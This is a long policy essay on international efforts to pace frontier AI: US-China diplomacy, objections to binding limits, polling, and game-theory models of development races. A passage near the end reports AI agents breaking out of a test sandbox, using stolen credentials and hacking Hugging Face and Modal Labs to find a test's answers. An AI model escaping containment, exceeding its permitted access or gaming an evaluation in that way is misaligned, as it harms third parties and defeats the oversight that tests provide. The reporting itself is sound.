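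Some also suspect that safety is an excuse for withholding technology. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned against safety rules that serve as "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a reference to American chip controls, or to rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council about OpenAI's agents breaking into his company over the summer. His staff tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

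The American order in June that cut all foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models strengthened the case for self-reliance. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its services on those models would have lost access to them overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in. Users can't lose access to Chinese models with published weights in this way.

Developing countries still have reason to care about safety, since they would be among the least able to cope if a cheap model helped criminals attack banks or hospitals. But slowing frontier AI development could either give them more time to catch up or make them wait longer for useful tools, and a government that expects a longer wait will be wary of restraint.

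Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself. The benefits may go mainly to the companies selling it, and the systems may not help development at all. Diplomatic texts give this objection less attention than it deserves. A country that borrows money to buy unreliable AI services could end up poorer and more dependent. Yet such countries can reasonably want to make that choice themselves.

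### What China proposes

China has built its diplomacy around this demand. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and supports discussions within the UN on a new international institution to govern it. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed without a vote.

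China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and it began a year later with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. China presents it to poorer countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating. It could work alongside the UN by providing the training and technology that UN bodies can't pay for. It could also compete with it, because a government that gets its models and engineers through a Chinese-led organisation may hesitate to oppose China in Geneva.

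These proposals serve China's interests. Countries that adopt Chinese models become customers for Chinese cloud services and, eventually, chips. A norm against denying technology also puts pressure on American export controls, and loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. But the proposals meet a real need, and in UN forums the United States has offered developing countries little that competes with them.

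The principle of an equal right to develop AI makes pacing difficult. A ceiling on training would have to override that right or apply it equally by holding everyone to the same level. Chinese leaders regularly say that AI must stay under human control, which could justify such a ceiling, but they have not proposed one. Their institutional plans would mostly speed up the spread of AI.

### Whether development would move elsewhere

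Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training and nobody else joined. A developer could not avoid the limits simply by moving its computers abroad, because American law can apply to an American company's work abroad, and the agreement could cover training anywhere. New companies are the more serious problem, because researchers could resign, find investors in a country outside the agreement and start again there.

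Developers in countries outside the agreement would still need chips. American firms design the leading ones, and the US government already requires licences to export many of them. If both host countries refused to supply large clusters to countries outside the agreement, a newcomer would depend on chips already in those countries. Control over the hardware matters more than location, and the rules of 16 November on rented computing power show that governments have noticed this. Chinese developers can already get round limits on what they may import by using chips in another country.

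How many countries an agreement needs depends on how strict it is. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s would take about twelve days to reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Many countries could house such a cluster, so a limit that low would need nearly universal membership or the threat of force. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach a limit a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the owners of very large data centres could break that limit quickly, and few countries have data centres that large.

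The number of countries an agreement needs grows as better training methods reduce the computing power a model requires. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ after two years. Chips will also spread as Gulf states and others build large data centres. A deal between two countries could work at first for a limit on the very largest training runs, but they would have to bring in others within a few years. The cases for a small agreement and a universal one conflict less than their supporters suggest, provided that the small agreement has room for new members and gives them a reason to join.

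### Trading access for limits

The obvious reason to join would be access to AI. Governments of countries without frontier AI developers would agree not to host unauthorised training runs, to register large clusters and to admit inspectors. In return they would get computing power, training for engineers and reliable access to advanced models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

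This would be a good bargain for a country with no large clusters, because it would receive help it needs now in return for forgoing clusters it may not want for years. The host countries have less to gain at first, because they would be giving help to prevent a danger that is still small. They would probably have to offer more later, when more countries had data centres and companies that wanted to use them.

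The host countries have to offer something they can withhold. Published weights are of little use for this, since anyone can download them whether or not their government has signed. Chips and rented computing power work better, because a supplier can stop deliveries or close an account. But the risk of being cut off also makes the offer less attractive. After the order in June, a government might reasonably ask for a guarantee that Washington won't cut it off for unrelated reasons. Without that guarantee, conditional access would look much like the denial of technology that Pakistan warned about.

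Another difficulty is that giving more countries access to models speeds up deployment. If developers in the host countries supplied a hundred more governments, they would have more money for research. Unless the agreement strictly limited model training, that money could go into larger models and the bargain could increase the pressure to develop faster. It would be safer to begin with computing power for small models, local data and technical training, which help poorer countries without funding the next frontier model.

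The largest possible trade of this kind is between the United States and China. China wants better chips, and the United States might want limits on how China uses them. Washington left out its most valuable offer when it kept export controls out of the September talks. Caution is reasonable because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up if they cheated. The trade would make sense only if American inspectors could check where the chips went and how they were used.

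The offer of better chips may also be losing value. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few because the country was building its own supply. He thought Chinese chip-makers were probably many years behind, though he belongs to the government that imposed the controls, which gives him a motive to believe this. The United States could still make a tempting offer if he is right, but it has less time to do so if Chinese chips improve quickly.

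### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are countries with economic or technical weight but no leading frontier developer. Several of them control things that developers need.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and chemicals, South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips. A few governments acting together could therefore, in principle, slow the supply of computing power to everyone.

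Countries that supply chipmaking equipment have so far used their control over it to support the United States. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment after pressure from Washington. Using this control against the United States would be far harder, because ASML's machines contain American components, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on the United States for their defence. It would also work slowly, because existing factories would keep producing chips for years. Equipment makers could do much to enforce a limit that both the United States and China wanted, especially by refusing to supply countries outside it, but they probably couldn't impose one.

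Market access is easier to use as leverage. The European Union can set conditions for selling a model to about 450 million people, and it would have more influence if Britain, Japan, India and others set the same conditions, because a developer would lose more revenue by ignoring all of them than by ignoring one small market. But a government that keeps a model out also denies it to its own firms, which will complain if competitors abroad are using it. Conditions on sale also have little effect on how a company uses a model internally.

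Evaluators may be the most useful thing a middle power can offer. Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body, and Burnham has offered to share it. A government without its own experts could rely on the institute's tests when deciding whether to allow a model. The institute could refuse to vouch for a developer that denied it proper access, but it can't compel an American company to open its training runs.

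China may also not trust a British institute to inspect its developers, because Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States. The network of public AI testing bodies that formed in 2024 had ten members, including Singapore and Kenya but not China. A joint team with Singaporean and Kenyan evaluators might be more acceptable to Beijing than a British or American one. The team would need years of practice, and would do better to start with models already on sale than with secret training projects.

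This fits Krasodomski's view that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Middle powers can write tests, provide inspectors and put countries that stay outside an agreement at a disadvantage. They can't replace the consent of the host countries, but they can ask for specific concessions in return for supporting a deal between those countries.

The incident channel would be a good place to start. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that it set a precedent other countries might follow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, just before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Britain could ask them to extend alerts to any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Neither power would lose its lead by agreeing, and Australia would not have to wait three months to learn about the next incident.

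## The case against international limits

Every plan for slowing frontier AI depends on American consent, and the US government opposes international limits. Its main objection is that they would override national sovereignty. Other critics argue that limits would take away the leading country's advantage, delay medical and economic gains, create a dangerously powerful enforcer, or help large companies shut out small ones.

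### Sovereignty

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the fullest official statement of the American view to the Security Council on 23 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he said the United States wholly rejected any attempt to build a "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence. He said Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. Kratsios wanted countries to build their own capacity to understand and use AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes his offer to allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology".

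One argument against international limits is that voters can't replace an international inspectorate the way they can replace a legislature that makes bad AI laws. The argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on AI being safe. It would also leave Congress free to impose strict limits on American developers.

The usual reply is that a government exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and no forum can force one on the United States. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered an earlier version of the objection in 2025. He said that claims the UN was getting into regulation were a misrepresentation, and that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. His answer holds for the UN's present bodies, but it wouldn't hold for a treaty with inspectors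 and a ceiling on training.

Other countries also have sovereignty to protect. Australia can pass any law about its health data, but it can't supervise the training of an agent in California that later breaks into a Medicare website. The United States already makes AI rules that apply abroad. Its November export rule covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports.

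The objection is strongest when a treaty hands decisions to someone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical director and Executive Council change the limits without asking ordinary members, so a country might find itself bound by limits quite different from those it accepted. A treaty with fixed limits, which members could change only by agreeing to an amendment, would avoid most of this problem but adapt more slowly as AI improved.

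### The leading country's advantage

President Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The worry is partly commercial and partly military, because a country with much better AI might find weaknesses in an enemy's networks first or design weapons faster.

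In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead in AI because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He also thought a comfortable lead would leave time for caution, so a country that gave up its lead would be less able to slow down when its systems became dangerous.

Some kinds of limit would reduce the American lead, which Finke estimates at seven months, more than others. If governments set a ceiling just above the best American model, Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached it, and the lead would soon be gone. If both countries instead halved their rate of progress, Chinese developers would need about fourteen months to reach the current American level. Amodei's proposal for common limits on the rate of progress is therefore less vulnerable to this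 objection than a ceiling, provided that China also slows down.

Cheating is a more serious worry. American employees can talk to reporters and American courts can force companies to disclose documents, so a secret project would probably be easier to hide in China. The United States might keep to an agreement while China broke it. Whether inspectors could prevent this depends on technology as much as politics, and a government that doubts they could has good reason not to sign.

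If they could, the objection would be much weaker, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips during a slowdown and its companies would keep their customers.

### What delay would cost

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Some of the people who most want to slow AI also expect large benefits from it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. If he is right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

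The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Considering only the interests of existing people, he found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. His argument therefore counts against a long halt in training more than against a short delay before release.

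*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies the same trade-off with a simple model. In one version, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop using it. The best time to stop depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. Over that time, incomes would grow about 55-fold and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If the value of extra income falls off faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, society should stop after four or five years, with about a 4% chance of extinction. When Jones assumed that AI would also lengthen lives, much larger risks became acceptable.

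This version assumes a fixed yearly risk, so waiting does not make AI safer. Supporters of pacing expect safety research to lower the risk during the delay, which changes the calculation a great deal. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would result in six million more deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. These reductions are small, but nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve them, and a delay that did not reduce the risk would only add deaths.

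Governments could also try to limit the most general models while letting medical research continue. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which is below the level at which even the draft treaty would require approval. But this answer is weaker now that general-purpose models are better at research. If the next cures come mainly from AI agents that can read papers, write code and plan experiments, specialised tools won't fully replace those agents.

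### The power of an enforcer

Whoever enforces an effective limit on AI might be more dangerous than AI. The economist Bryan Caplan set out the general form of this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), an essay on how a tyranny might last indefinitely. Rival countries put pressure on a dictatorship, because its people can see that others live better and its rulers fear falling behind. A world government would face no such pressure. Caplan thought that fear of other catastrophes might lead people to accept a world government, and that such a government could be the worse danger.

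Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, applied a similar argument to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that to stop people from training powerful models, governments would have to monitor how everyone uses computers, and that the few organisations still allowed to build such models would gain a great deal of power over everyone else. He preferred to spread the technology widely so that people could use it to defend themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likewise argues that confining AI to a few developers makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of them can then affect everyone.

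An international agreement doesn't need a world government, however. Its inspectors could have the right to visit only a few hundred large data centres and report what they found, with no police or army. Members could also divide the work so that no country controlled both the inspections and the decision about how to respond.

That reply works for a limit on very large training runs but much less well for the draft treaty, because policing small clusters and research would require much closer monitoring, and members could resort to military force. Critics have good reason to fear such an arrangement, even though it would fall far short of a world government.

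Power may become concentrated without an agreement too, if a few people end up controlling a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues warned. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly will find an international enforcer easier to justify.

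### Rules that favour large companies

Some people suspect that the heads of the largest AI companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account by the economist George Stigler, argues that an established industry lobbies harder than the public because it has more to gain from a rule than each member of the public has to lose. It lobbies especially for rules that make it difficult for new firms to enter.

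A rule can favor large companies even if nobody intends it to. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's data protection law in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Shortly after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google, so the market among those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. The effect faded by the end of that year, so it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

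Governments can reduce the problem by applying limits only above a high level of compute. A start-up that can't afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have nothing to report and no tests to pay for. But a high threshold doesn't solve the problem under a freeze. Under the draft treaty, OpenAI or Google could keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while a new company could not legally train a rival model. Whatever its merits for safety, such a rule would protect today's leaders from most new competitors. A treaty could tax their extra profits or require them to license their models, but the draft doesn't deal with this.

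Companies can also capture policy by preventing regulation. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which subjects policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. The possibility of capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who writes a rule and whom it exempts, but it doesn't show that small firms or the public would be better off with no rule.

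### Which objections also reach voluntary commitments

Some critics of a treaty accept softer cooperation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, opposed a global AI regulator in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), but supported continued communication and coordination among governments, developers and professional bodies. Other critics also have reasons to distrust voluntary commitments.

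| Objection | Binding limits | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Applies mainly if an outside body can change or enforce the rules | Hardly applies, since a government can ignore them |
| Lost advantage | Applies if rivals stay out or cheat | Applies more strongly, because nothing holds rivals to their promises |
| Delayed benefits | Applies | Applies to the extent that companies really wait |
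| Power of an enforcer | Applies | Does not apply unless a government later enforces them |
| Regulatory capture | Applies | Applies, especially when large developers write the standards |

The lost-advantage objection also applies to voluntary limits, since a country that keeps a pledge can lose its lead to one that ignores it. Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause for much the same reason. This is awkward for anyone who opposes binding limits on the grounds that voluntary ones are safer for the leading country. On this point alone, an American official who cares most about the lead should prefer an enforceable deal with China to a pledge that only American companies take seriously.

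The US government also worries that voluntary cooperation will gradually turn into global governance. Kratsios warned the Council about this shift, which is roughly what supporters of soft law hope for. The US has nevertheless endorsed voluntary texts, including the Carolina Principles, when they left each country free to make its own policy.

### How firm the American position is

The Trump administration has a settled policy of opposing global AI governance. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that the administration "totally" rejected global AI governance and that bureaucracies and centralised control would spoil AI's promise (AFP, *US 'totally'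 rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department offered an alternative called "innovation sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes it as a partnership among free-market economies in which countries would contribute to new technology without trying to build every part of it themselves. Helberg also presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, based on the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

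Trump's own view of the danger has been less steady. After Amodei published his essay on pacing in September, Trump called the threat to humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Roytburg notes that the same post mentioned the administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, so Trump wasn't ruling out government control of them. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme".

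Two days later he and Xi agreed to set up the dialogue and incident channel. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports differ on what he said next. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same words from the White House press pool. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

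The difference matters because only "robust regulation" would include strong American laws. "Globalist regulation" seems the more likely wording, since Trump had used "globalist" about AI at the UN and had just accepted the idea of guardrails. Either version rules out an international regulator. IANS noted that the circulated extracts announced no new order, bill or rule.

Between September and November, Trump went from dismissing the danger to saying that governments should manage it, but he didn't change his view of who should do so. This leaves some room for agreements that the United States makes directly with China, or that each country carries out under its own laws, but almost none for a UN body with power over American companies. The change could also reverse, because it was so quick and depended so much on one person.

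Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. Their rhetoric certainly sets them apart, but when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, China didn't join them either, according to Roytburg. In Shenzhen, Xi urged wider adoption of AI as an engine of growth. Even if the US government changed its position, supporters of a treaty would still have to persuade the Chinese government.

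### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the Blue Tsunami Means for AI Policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely.

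Such legislation would probably be national, and it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Congress has even less power to start an international agreement. The president conducts negotiations, and a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Some agreements need only ordinary majorities in both houses, but they also need the president's signature. The new Congress can't make China an offer itself, but it can hold hearings, pay for research on inspections and pass limits that the United States might later offer to China.

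The public is much more worried about speed than the administration is. In *Most Adults Think AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, so a Republican president who agreed to slow AI down would not necessarily be defying Republican voters. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

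None of these results measures support for an international agreement. People may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, and a ceiling on training compute would do little about any of those soon. People can also want AI to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China. Nor do the polls show how much voters would give up to slow AI. The midterm results suggest that AI still mattered less to most voters than other issues.

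Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The Indonesian and Brazilian governments may therefore face less public pressure to slow AI than the US government. A more useful poll would ask people in both groups of countries whether they would accept a specific deal in which American and Chinese companies slowed down equally under inspection and some new medicines and products were delayed by a year or two.

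## Whether rivals would gain from slowing down together

American and Chinese companies might all benefit from slowing down equally but never start, because none wants to slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why with two players and a few numbers.

### A two-player race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. A higher number means an outcome the developer prefers, considering both profit and safety.

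| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2. Each would get 3 if both slowed. Promising to slow doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in July 2026.

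The result changes if racing alone is worth only 2.5. A now does better by slowing if B slows, but still does better by racing if B races. Its choice depends on p, the probability that B will slow:

- Slowing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p.
- Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p.

A does better by slowing once the chance that its rival will also slow, p, exceeds two thirds. At 60%, A still races, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.3 and slowing 2.2. At 80%, it slows, because slowing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and racing 2.4. This is an assurance game, in which both players want to slow and only doubt about the other prevents them. A non-binding declaration could be enough if it made each side confident that the other would slow, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing.

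A penalty can also make slowing worthwhile. If the payoff for racing alone is again 4, and inspectors catch a racer with probability q and impose a penalty F, the expected penalty is qF. Racing is then worth 4 − qF against a player who slows, compared with 3 for slowing, and 2 − qF against a player who races, compared with 1 for slowing. In both cases slowing is at least as good as racing when qF is at least 1. F therefore has to be at least 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and at least 10 if they catch a tenth. A penalty of 10 is more than three times the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the table. Few governments could make such a threat believable, so better detection is probably more practical than harsher punishment.

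Players who face the same choice repeatedly can punish cheating without inspectors, provided each eventually sees what the other did. A player who cheats gains 1 now, but if the other then races for good, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The slowdown holds if each round matters to the players at least half as much as the one before. This works for trade disputes, which can go on for decades, but it works badly for AI if one breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead, could settle the race. The cheated side would then have no later round in which to respond.

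### Which beliefs decide the game

Nobody can measure these payoffs, so whether companies and governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what they believe, above all about how dangerous AI is.

Suppose that a race, whether by one side or both, has a probability r of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, and that a joint slowdown avoids it. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − r), which falls below the 3 from slowing together once r exceeds 25%. If r is 10%, the probability many experts give for human extinction, racing alone is worth 3.6 and is still the better option. But 0 is a mild score for extinction, only one point worse than slowing alone. If the score is −10, the threshold drops to about 7%. Two officials who agree on the odds could therefore disagree about whether to race because one considers the catastrophe worse than the other does.

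Fear of catastrophe alone doesn't make it sensible for a developer to slow down while a rival races. If B will race anyway, A faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does, and if the world survives, A gets a payoff of 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Even a badly frightened developer may therefore keep racing. It has a selfish reason to slow down only if its own racing adds enough danger to outweigh what it gains by racing.

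The payoff from racing alone also depends on how much a lead is worth. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, which would put the payoff well above 4. It would be lower if AI spreads gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a rival could catch up before the lead was worth much.

A joint slowdown is worth 3 only if the players can use the time. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

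The table also assumes that both players gain equally from slowing, which may be wrong for the United States and China. A joint slowdmight keep China in second place. Suppose the Chinese government values a joint slowdown at 1.5 and a race at 2. Even if it trusted the Americans completely, it would refuse the deal unless they added something worth at least 0.5, such as access to chips. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Some Westerners fear the opposite, and *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that the plan would help China win. Both complaints could be sincere, since each side can imagine a version of the deal in which it slows down more than the other.

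### What models of technology races add

Real races have more than two competitors, and a developer can choose how much care to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model with both features in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

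If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, where μ is how much skill matters to winning and e is the enmity between teams. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill decides most races.

If every team knows everyone's skill, how careful the winner can be depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where e is the level of enmity. If it took more care, the runner-up would prefer to drop some of its own precautions and overtake. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.5 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. Halving the enmity reduces that 90% to 80%.

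The formulas give these average risks when μ and e are both 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages depend on the scale chosen for the example and are not forecasts. The important result is that risk rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about their position in the race. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes some care in case it is already winning. Once it learns that a rival is just behind, it cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead.

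That finding is a warning for governments that want companies to be more open. If developers published exactly how capable their unreleased models were, each might see how close the others had come and hurry. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, and parties to an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it. An evaluator could confirm that a company had stayed within a limit without telling its rivals how good its next model was.

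Amodei (2026) wrote in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The logic of *Racing to the Precipice* implies that competition among the American companies endangers safety even without pressure from China. A slowdown among American companies alone could therefore relieve some of the pressure, but only until Chinese developers came close.

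Other models follow a race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers earn something in each of many rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more. When the finish is near, developers that ignore safety are bound to win. Even then, regulation helps only in a middle range of risk, because developers take care out of self-interest when the risk is high enough, and society is better off with faster development when it is low enough.

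In the model's basic version, a careless developer suffers all the harm from a disaster it causes. When a runaway agent harms other people, its developer has less reason to be careful, so rules should be useful in a wider range of cases. And if AI is helping to build its successors, the race may be near its end, when the model predicts the worst behaviour.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the same kind of race but gives some developers far more connections and influence than others. This reduces the conflict between private and public interest, and persuading a well-connected minority to be safe can lead the rest to do the same. The result is mildly encouraging for an agreement that begins with a few leading companies. However, it assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well, and a company that hopes to overtake the leaders may do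 the opposite.

Researchers have also had people play an AI race game for money. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a company forward 1 step at a cost, and an unsafe move takes it forward 1.5 steps. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader takes the prize but may suffer a setback, which is more likely the more unsafe moves it made. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people often chose unsafe moves even when the risk of a setback could reach 90%, especially when they were behind. A player in a laboratory has much less at stake than a company, and no board, regulator or public to answer to. Still, the experiment suggests that developers who are behind are the most likely to abandon a slowdown, perhaps because they have no lead to protect.

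### What the developers said

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which the UN's Scientific Panel later examined. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype broke out of a closed test environment while taking a cybersecurity test. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and more flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. According to Axios, the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

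A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could push AI's abilities beyond what people can understand or control. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

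The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause but didn't want a pause. In terms of the game, they were asking for a higher q and a way to be more confident about p. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

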